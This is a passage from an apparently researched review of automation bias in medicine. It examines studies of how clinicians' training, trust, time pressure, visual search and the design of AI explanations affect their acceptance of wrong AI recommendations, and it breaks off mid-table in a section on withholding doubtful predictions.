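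Every participant had taken the training, so the trial shows that 20 hours of it did not remove the effect of wrong advice. But as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group, so the trial can't show whether training reduced that effect. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, in which case the training gave no protection, or they might have lost 28, in which case it halved the loss. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, and then to receive sound or flawed advice. With 44 trained and 44 untrained physicians and results as variable as these, such a trial could estimate the effect of training to within about eight points.

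Part of the training also had little to do with the test, because skill in writing prompts doesn't help a physician judge a recommendation that someone else has already obtained. Physicians also have to remember a course when they need it, which isn't true of the behavioural nudge that the same group later tested in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

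Wrong information from any source might have done the same harm. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. That help may have been large. In an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained physicians worked through up to six cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The physicians who later saw planted errors scored much higher than 42.6%, but they were different people and may have had different cases, so the comparison doesn't show that flawed advice is better than none. Still, much of the 14 points could come from the loss of correct advice rather than from mistakes the AI caused.

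The earlier trial can't show that AI education is needed either, because all its participants were trained, though its abstract presents the result as evidence of a critical need for it. In the American trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians who had not taken such a course. Training might explain why the physicians in Pakistan gained so much more, but they also had far more room to improve, since their colleagues without the model scored only 42.6%, compared with 74% in the American trial. Even after training, the physicians who could consult the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so they were still missing or rejecting some of its good advice.

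### Lectures and supervised practice for students

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. As in the trials in Pakistan, everyone had the training, so the result can't show what the lecture contributed. The weakest students gained most, but some of them had probably made a poor first attempt and would have improved on a second one anyway.

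Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful, but the ratings are weak evidence for that. A student who changed an answer because of the chatbot was right to call it influential, even if the new answer was worse. Asking students how confident they were in their new rankings would have been a better test.

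Longer supervised practice might do more than a lecture. Ong and colleagues describe a study by Xin and colleagues of 372 senior medical students who used AI tools under the supervision of experienced clinicians during 12 months of hospital placements. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy later reported more critical thinking. All of this was self-reported in questionnaires, so it doesn't establish that the students would have rejected a wrong recommendation.

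### Practice with a system that fails

Older experiments on process control, the work of supervising automated machinery, provide clearer evidence that training can change how people check a system. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and a graph of recent readings.

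The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training. The experimenter gave these students feedback after each training unit to make sure they noticed the failures. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, then gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

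| Error in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were tiny, and the first row represents 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. Still, the difference is large, and the second row supports it. Once the students who had only been warned had experienced one real failure, a missed alarm, they did almost as well as the others, so they seem to have learned something from it that they had not learned from the warning.

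Experiencing missed alarms in training did not protect the students from a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment that did the opposite, with the aid giving false diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. Radiologists who practise only with false marks may therefore be no better at finding cancers that an AI leaves unmarked. Their training would need to include both false marks and missed cancers.

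Checking more would have helped most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, they had looked at an average of 49% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 89% for the students who later caught the error. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had just looked at all the readings that proved it wrong. A habit of checking would not have been enough for these students because, like the nurse at the drug cabinet, they already had the contrary evidence in front of them.

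*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also worked on the experiments in which training helped, and those results are compatible with the review if "prevented" means eliminated. In Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, failures of the aid affected people more strongly than positive experience with it. How long the effect of experiencing failures lasts is unclear, because Bahner's students took the test in the same session as the training.

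It is also unclear how well the method would work in medicine. In the simulation, participants could check whether the aid was right with a few mouse clicks. A clinician who has only a photograph of a wound has no further information to check, and might respond to a few bad experiences by rejecting more advice, right or wrong.

### Whether skill survives routine use of AI

Training would have limited value if clinicians lost their skill once they worked with AI every day. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021 the centres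 introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. They switched it on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the doctors were mainly finding fewer of the less dangerous adenomas. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

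A change in the patients could also explain the drop. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

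With AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, no better than before AI was introduced, although the same device had raised detection by about 20% in an earlier randomised trial. The patients could have had fewer adenomas, or clinicians could have become less vigilant, with the AI only partly compensating. Either would lower the rate both with and without AI, so these results don't show which occurred.

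The size of the drop also varied from centre to centre:

| Centre | Without AI, before its introduction | Without AI, after its introduction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But that would also tend to raise unusually low rates, and the rates at the other two centres did not rise.

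These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that their skills were unlikely to change much in three months. They make this argument to rule out a general trend, but it also counts against deskilling. If AI did cause the drop, it probably affected the doctors' attention more than their ability, and attention might recover more quickly.

A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a hospital for three years with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 patients whose doctors used AI with 2,356 similar patients whose doctors did not. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% maintained a higher rate, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not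 deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI. It also mistakenly places the Polish drop mainly among less experienced doctors, though all 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) describes a less reassuring pattern in the Japanese data. Doctors without AI found 31 invasive cancers, while doctors with AI found only 16. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, doctors are making errors of omission while the AI is running, which is a different problem from losing skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team points out that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI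 to see them. The team thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. It maintains that its study found no evidence of deskilling, but says research so far varies too much to support definitive conclusions.

Neither study followed beginners, who might never acquire the skill if they relied on AI from the start, a risk Ong and colleagues call "never skilling". The limited evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. The Japanese team cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which using detection software during initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

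Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about such software for *When AI Meets Expertise*. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, mid-career endoscopists used the software mostly as a safety net, and most late-career endoscopists had stopped using it. Barkun and colleagues propose that early-career doctors practise both with and without AI to learn when to rely on it. Alternating days with and without AI, as at the Polish centres, would provide that practice and let each department regularly measure how well its doctors detect adenomas on their own.

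## Perceived benefit, trust and the effort of checking

Skill and training affect how well clinicians can check a recommendation, but their opinion of the system may affect how hard they try. A common account of automation bias is that reviewers who expect a system to help come to trust it, so they check less and accept more of its errors. The German wound-care experiment seems to fit this account, since participants who saw more benefit in the system accepted slightly more of its mistakes. However, the later analysis found no significant effect of trust on accuracy.

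This account links four things that researchers measure separately:

| | What it concerns | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | How effective, efficient and useful this system is | Ratings of the system |
| Propensity to trust technology | Machines in general | Agreement with statements such as "Technology is reliable" |
| Trust in the system | This system, or one of its recommendations | Agreement with statements such as "I believe in the system" |
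| Reliance | What the reviewer does | Accepted recommendations or changed answers |

Trust in technology as a whole, trust in a specific tool and reliance on that tool don't always go together. A doctor might think technology is generally reliable, distrust a particular triage tool, and still follow it at three in the morning because checking would take ten minutes.

### Trust among dermatologists

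Küper and colleagues studied how trust relates to behaviour in 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". After each rating, the AI's rating appeared next to the slider, and the dermatologist could change their own. The researchers had told the dermatologists that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 pictures.

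The dermatologists rarely changed their answers. When their first answer was wrong and the recommendation was right, they switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (a relative AI reliance of 10.04%). When their first answer was right and the recommendation was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (a relative self-reliance of 85.6%). Too little trust therefore led to far more wrong answers (1,245) than too much trust (82). Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, whereas accepting every recommendation would have brought it to 79%.

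Yet their false agreement rate may have been high. When the AI was wrong, their final answer was also wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases (56%), mostly because they had been wrong from the start. The false agreement rate was at most 56%, because Küper and colleagues counted slider positions near the middle as wrong even when the AI's rating was clearly on one side.

After the last picture, the dermatologists rated their trust in the system on a five-point scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with relative AI reliance about 5 percentage points higher and relative self-reliance about 7 percentage points lower. This means that dermatologists who trusted the AI more switched to its answer more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. On these figures, an extra point of trust would lead to about 1.6 more right answers for every 100 right recommendations and about 3.6 fewer for every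 100 wrong ones. It would raise accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 70% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, as in the wound-care experiment, it would lower accuracy by about one percentage point, a difference few studies could detect.

Küper and colleagues report that trust explained up to 24.1% of the variance in reliance. That figure appears to be the correlation (0.24), which must be squared to give the share of variance. Their test statistics imply that trust explained only about 6% of the variance in AI reliance and 4% in self-reliance.

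Dermatologists with a higher propensity to trust technology trusted this system more, and that trust in turn went with higher AI reliance and lower self-reliance. Experience had a small effect in the opposite direction through trust. Twenty more years in dermatology went with an AI reliance about 2 points lower and a self-reliance about 2 points higher. Experienced dermatologists were no more accurate than their colleagues, with or without the AI, so they seem to have been more sceptical of all its advice and not much better at spotting its errors. Interest in technology, a feeling of control over it and enjoyment of hard thinking had no significant effect on trust or reliance.

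The researchers planned to test all these factors in a single model, but the model failed two of four fit tests, so they analysed each factor separately. These analyses don't show how much each factor would matter with the others held constant.

### Why the timing of a rating matters

Küper and colleagues asked about trust after the task, so trust may have resulted from agreeing with the AI rather than caused it. The benefit ratings in the wound-care experiment have the same weakness.

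The AI was right on 79% of the pictures, but it matched the dermatologists' first answers at most 64% of the time. A dermatologist who assumed their own answers were correct would have concluded that the AI was much less accurate than advertised. One who made the same mistakes as the AI would have had a higher opinion of it. People who have just changed an answer to match the AI's may also rate it highly to justify the change.

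This problem is less likely to affect propensity to trust technology, because one AI's performance on 24 pictures should hardly change what someone thinks of machines in general. But the dermatologists answered the propensity questions after the task too. Researchers could establish the direction of causation more firmly by asking about expectations before the first case, or by randomly giving some reviewers a more favourable description of the same system.

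### Lower trust without rejection

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of 68 participants in the United States, 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and the recommendation was wrong in 11 of them. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, then rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, transparency and how likely they would be to act on it. They learned whether it was right, and gained or lost ten points, only after giving these ratings.

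Participants who said before the task that they would like to use AI in their practice gave its recommendations higher trust ratings, with each point on the five-point intention question associated with 0.39 points more trust. Their general trust in AI, also measured beforehand, made no clear difference once the model included intention. Because intention was measured before the task, it provides better evidence that favourable expectations lead to trust than a rating taken afterwards would, though the link was clear in only one of the two sets of cases. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether the participants keenest on AI also accepted more of its errors.

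Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), even though they trusted them an average of 0.77 points less than correct ones. They rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16%), including 26 cases in which time ran out before they answered. The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. Average trust on the fifth case was only about 3.5, before participants had received any feedback on it, but 28 of the 68 still accepted the recommendation.

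The averages could have arisen without anyone accepting advice they distrusted. They would look much the same if half the participants had noticed each error, distrusted the recommendation and rejected it, while the other half had noticed nothing and accepted it as usual. Acceptance fell from about 84% for right recommendations to 50% for wrong ones. If people rated their trust 2.3 points higher for recommendations they accepted than for those they rejected, this fall alone would lower average trust by 0.77 points. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that individuals recognised errors before accepting the recommendations.

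The order of the questions is also a problem. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and then rated it on the same screen, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit their choice. One of the three ratings, the likelihood of acting on the recommendation, measures almost the same thing as the choice.

Choudhury and colleagues contrast how often the nurses in their pilot accepted errors with the low reliance of Küper's dermatologists, and suggest that specialist knowledge and the type of task may explain the difference. Much of the contrast comes from comparing different measures. The dermatologists seldom changed their answers, but they were wrong in as many as 56% of the cases where the AI was wrong, against 50% for the nurses. Choudhury and colleagues did not record what the nurses would have decided without the AI, so the 50% also includes errors they would have made anyway.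 Diagnosing patients is not usually a nurse's job, so many of them may have had little basis for rejecting a plausible answer.

Participants trusted the AI less when they found a case difficult, but their ratings also differed less between right and wrong recommendations. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. It is plausible, though, because people who can't work out the diagnosis have reason to doubt any recommendation and no good way to tell which ones are wrong.

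### How hard a recommendation is to check

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, only six of them from health care, in which people could in principle have checked an automated system's output and done the task by hand. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis where checking the system's answer was complicated. Researchers had generally believed that the bias occurs only when people are doing several things at once. Few of the studies had tested whether their results differed significantly from a control condition, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

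In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe lists of medicines on a simulated system. One medicine on each list would have endangered the patient. Students could check medicines in a built-in drug reference, and a log recorded which entries they opened and for how long. The researchers told them that the system's safety alerts could be wrong and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

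Every student worked with correct alerts, with wrong alerts and without alerts. In the wrong-alert condition, the system gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one. Fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine in this condition than when they had no alerts. When students used the references, they spent 34% of their time on them without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. The researchers rotated the patients among the conditions and randomised their order, so this is good evidence that the alerts themselves reduced checking.

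It's less certain how many errors the reduced checking caused. Students who didn't open the relevant entry made more errors, but students chose whether to open it, so those who did may have made fewer errors partly because they were more careful or knowledgeable.

Many students who did check still got it wrong. When the system gave a false alert, 45.9% of those who opened the entry contradicting it still followed the alert and withheld a safe medicine. When the system failed to flag a dangerous medicine, 46% of those who opened its entry prescribed it, compared with 35% when there were no alerts. Because that 35% missed or misunderstood the warning without a system to rely on, only some of these failures can count as automation bias.

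These figures help explain why people might reasonably check a trusted system less. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and reveals 54% of errors, roughly the rate for false alerts. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a clinician will catch about one error every 37 checks, or 12 minutes of checking. If they believe it is wrong only 1% of the time, they will expect to spend about an hour for each error they catch. A prescriber might be willing to spend an hour to prevent a fatal overdose but not a mild rash. Trust becomes a problem when clinicians underestimate the error rate, or when they apply an average rate to a patient for whom the system is much less reliable.

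If checks were quicker or more revealing, they would seem more worth the effort, and nobody would have to be more suspicious. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the first report on the students' experiment, notes, however, that interventions to encourage checking had had little success.

In their review, Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes. But in the prescribing results, the students who missed dangerous medicines had experienced a lower load than those who caught them. Catching an error takes effort, so a high load can be a sign that someone is checking. Students also spent a smaller share of their time on the references when they had eight medicines to prescribe instead of three (20% versus 34%), but the longer lists did not lead to more automation bias. Removing tedious steps from a check will probably help, but making the whole task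 feel effortless may not.

### Time pressure

Clinicians often have less time to check than these students did. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged each image without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half of the images, they had ten seconds, shown on a countdown.

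The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common test. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a fuller analysis of the same experiment, also reports how much weight the experts gave the AI.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
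| Average error in the harmful switches | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent, though their data don't firmly support either claim. Harmful switches made up about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates whether or not the experts were hurried. With 280 estimates in each condition, however, the true rate under time pressure could be up to four per hundred higher or lower than the rate without it. The errors in the harmful switches were about eight points larger under the countdown, but they varied so much that a gap of this size between two groups of 19 switches could easily be chance.

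The weights are more informative because they are based on all 560 estimates. If the AI's estimate for an image had been 20 points higher, the expert's final estimate would have been about 8 points higher without the countdown and nearly 10 points higher with it. This difference in behaviour is much too small to make errors eight points larger, and some of it may not be deference. Hurried experts gave less accurate first estimates, which are worse predictors of what the same person will say two weeks later. The statistical model would then give more weight to the AI even if the experts relied on it no more than usual.

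If hurried experts did rely on the AI more, they were probably right to, because they were more accurate with the AI and a countdown than they had been alone with unlimited time. Relying on it is dangerous when the AI is badly wrong and a longer look would have revealed the error. A ten-second countdown may also be a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting and the pathologist can choose which ones to spend more time on.

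The experts were also more confident with the AI, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 5 compared with 3.30 alone. They moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were more confident in the result, which *Stuck on Suggestions* interprets as confidence increasing reliance. However, the experts rated their confidence after making each estimate, so moving closer to the AI may have made them more confident.

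### Where readers look

Pathologists and radiologists check an AI's reading mainly by looking at the image, and eye-tracking can record this. In the study by Taib and colleagues, NHS screening readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked with it than when they worked alone, but their eyes moved almost the same way both times. On those mammograms, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it.

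Such a small decrease seems unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections. The readers may have looked in the wrong places, or they may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The rate of fixations doesn't show which happened, since it includes pauses anywhere on the image. Reading times give some support to the idea that readers pay less attention to unmarked images. According to AuntMinnie, readers spent 25 seconds on cases without any AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. But an image with four marks has more to examine and may also be harder to read.

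In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists who used AI detected cancer more accurately, even though they spent more time on suspicious areas of a mammogram and less on the rest of the breast. This change in attention could save time when the AI has marked the cancer, but it could also make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer the AI hasn't marked. Marks can also widen the search. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who saw boxes around possible abnormalities found them sooner, but they took longer over the whole image and looked at more of the lungs.

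### The right category and the wrong plan

Some clinicians interpret a case correctly and still act on the AI's wrong advice. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents read written breast-imaging reports and chose both a category for how suspicious the findings were and a plan, such as a biopsy. The AI's risk estimate came with a sentence interpreting it.

When the AI's estimate was wrong, the residents chose the right category in 93 of 150 readings. In 18 of those 93 readings (19.4%), they still chose the wrong plan that the estimate implied. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that the reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of readings. They conclude that trainees can classify a finding independently of the AI but still follow it when they decide what to do.

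The 4.3% is hard to reconcile with the study's totals. In readings with a wrong estimate, residents chose the right plan 101 times and the right category 93 times. Readings with the right plan but the wrong category must therefore have outnumbered the reverse by eight. The researchers may have counted only wrong categories that matched the AI's suggestion, but then the two percentages aren't comparable. Wrong estimates did lower accuracy more for plans (by 17 points) than for categories (by 11 points), but the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

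The results for junior residents on the cancer cases provide better evidence that the AI influenced plans separately from categories:

| AI's risk estimate | Right category | Right plan |
|---|---|---|
| Right (high) | 11 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Wrong (too low) | 4 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

When the AI's estimate was right, junior residents chose the right plan in at least 12 readings where their own category was wrong. Many had apparently not recognised how suspicious the findings were, but they acted on the AI's number, which would have benefited the patient. Following a wrong estimate in the same way would have harmed patients. The junior residents may have been deferring to the AI whether it was right or wrong.

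Dusunceli Atman and colleagues call this a delegation of responsibility, in which trainees use the AI's estimate for reassurance. The researchers did not ask residents for their reasons, so other explanations are possible. Some of the 18 mismatches may have been ordinary mistakes, because residents also chose the wrong plan in 24 of the 150 readings where the estimate was correct. Others may have been deliberate caution. A resident who thinks a lump is harmless but sees a high risk estimate might order a biopsy because an unnecessary biopsy is a less serious mistake than a missed cancer. Caution can't justify sending a patient home because of a low estimate after classifying the findings as suspicious. The researchers don't report how many of the 18 mismatches went in each direction.

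Residents who chose the right category and then followed the AI had the correct information before they acted, as did the nurse at the drug cabinet. A hospital that tests only whether reviewers describe a case correctly could miss this failure, so it should also check whether their final decisions are right.

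## How and when the recommendation is shown

Hospitals can change the design of a screen more easily than the skill or attitudes of its users. A decision support system can explain its recommendations, hide the ones most likely to be wrong, attach a warning to them, or withhold its recommendations until the clinician has recorded an answer. Each of these changes should help clinicians reject wrong recommendations, but each could also make them reject correct ones or never see them. Clinicians' performance when the AI is right therefore matters as much as their performance when it is wrong.

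### Explanations

An explanation should give the clinician something to check. If a system diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a part of the X-ray where the lung is clear, the clinician can see that the diagnosis has no basis.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023) tested this idea with deliberately biased models. In the study, 457 American clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). One biased model overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, these areas were often irrelevant to the disease.

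The clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Predictions from a normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The heat maps did little harm, but they did not help clinicians recognize unreliable predictions as intended. To use a heat map this way, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant and then conclude that the prediction is unreliable.

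Language models can give their reasons in words, which should be easier to assess. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a bare answer, step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each. The bare answers averaged 63 words but mostly restated the case.

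| | Bare answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI's (first) diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 12.2 points | 2.5 points |

The figures are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases with sound explanations from cases whose explanations contained errors. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

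The ranked list did worst, although doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases. The right one was second in three of those cases and missing from the list in the other four. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it.

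That may be true, but the AI also made different mistakes in each format, and those in the ranked lists may have been more plausible. In one case, a woman's eye melanoma had spread to her liver and spine, and the list began with "metastatic carcinoma". A radiologist might well have written something similar without the AI. The published results do not show how often the unaided group made the same mistakes as the AI, so it is unclear how much of the 63–80% the lists caused.

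Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists using it to spot the AI's errors. Their figures don't support this explanation for its advantage over bare answers, because radiologists followed roughly 30% of wrong diagnoses in both formats. The advantage came from cases where the AI was right. With step-by-step reasoning, the AI was right in 80% of cases and radiologists followed about 92% of its right diagnoses, so they reached the right answer by following the AI in 74% of all cases. With bare answers, the AI was right in 75% of cases and radiologists followed about 89% of its right diagnoses, which gives 67%. This seven-point gap accounts for the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups.

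Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning behind them contained errors (94%) as when it was sound (91%). They may have recognised the diagnosis as correct and ignored the reasoning, but the result is little evidence that they checked each step.

To compare the formats more fairly, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Accuracy was 94% with reasoning, 96% with the ranked list, 90% with the bare answer and 78% without AI. These percentages imply that only eight cases qualified, and the AI must have been right in nearly all of them for accuracy to be so high. The test therefore shows that format made little difference to how radiologists used good advice, but it shows almost nothing about how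 they handled bad advice. In a regression covering all 20 cases, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after adjusting for the AI's correctness, but this analysis can't fully separate the effect of the format from that of the particular cases the AI got wrong.

A larger experiment on skin disease separated the effects of right and wrong advice more clearly. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a range of skin conditions. Each participant saw one of four displays: the prediction with a confidence figure, a heat map, similar images from other patients, or a written explanation from a language model. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images shown to the public.

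| Display, shown to the public | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when the AI was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 8.6 points | 14.6 points | 63% |
| Heat map | 9.5 points | 15.3 points | 62% |
| Similar images | 10.9 points | 17.0 points | 61% |
| Written explanation | 13.4 points | 21.1 points | 61% |

Written explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. They increased the gain and the loss by similar proportions, so the AI accuracy needed to break even hardly changed. People given a written explanation followed the AI more, but they were barely better at telling when to follow it. Because the AI was right five times out of six, following it more still helped, and written explanations raised overall accuracy the most (by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction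 alone).

The explanations were persuasive partly because the researchers had the language model generate a justification for each prediction from a separate image classifier, right or wrong. When the classifier mislabeled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Such asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, and someone without medical training would have little reason to doubt the explanation.

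The physicians, by contrast, did best with the prediction alone and gained least from written explanations, according to Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to the AI's errors. However, physicians working alone put the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen far however they responded to wrong advice. A fairer test would use conditions that physicians usually recognise.

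Specialists may get more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of them and fell for 20. The average could have risen because dermatologists rejected more of the AI's errors or because they accepted more of its correct advice, and only the first would be a reduction in automation bias.

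### Withholding doubtful predictions

Some systems hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, so that clinicians make the decision without being influenced by them. This design is called selective prediction.

Early estimates of the benefit of hiding misleading AI outputs were promising. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. They identified the range of AI scores that most often misled the clinicians and calculated that hiding those outputs would cut automation bias by about 42%. But they never showed clinicians a system with outputs hidden, so the calculation assumes that clinicians who know an output has been hidden will decide just as they would without AI.

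Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. All seven authors had worked on the JAMA study of biased models, and they used the same medical problem. They recruited 259 clinicians who care for hospital patients in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients and chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could need any combination of the three, or none.

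The clinicians worked on the first three cases without the AI. For the other six, the AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each disease, and three of these cases included at least one prediction that was likely to mislead. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that were likely to mislead, but still saw the scores for the patient's other possible diseases.

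| | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
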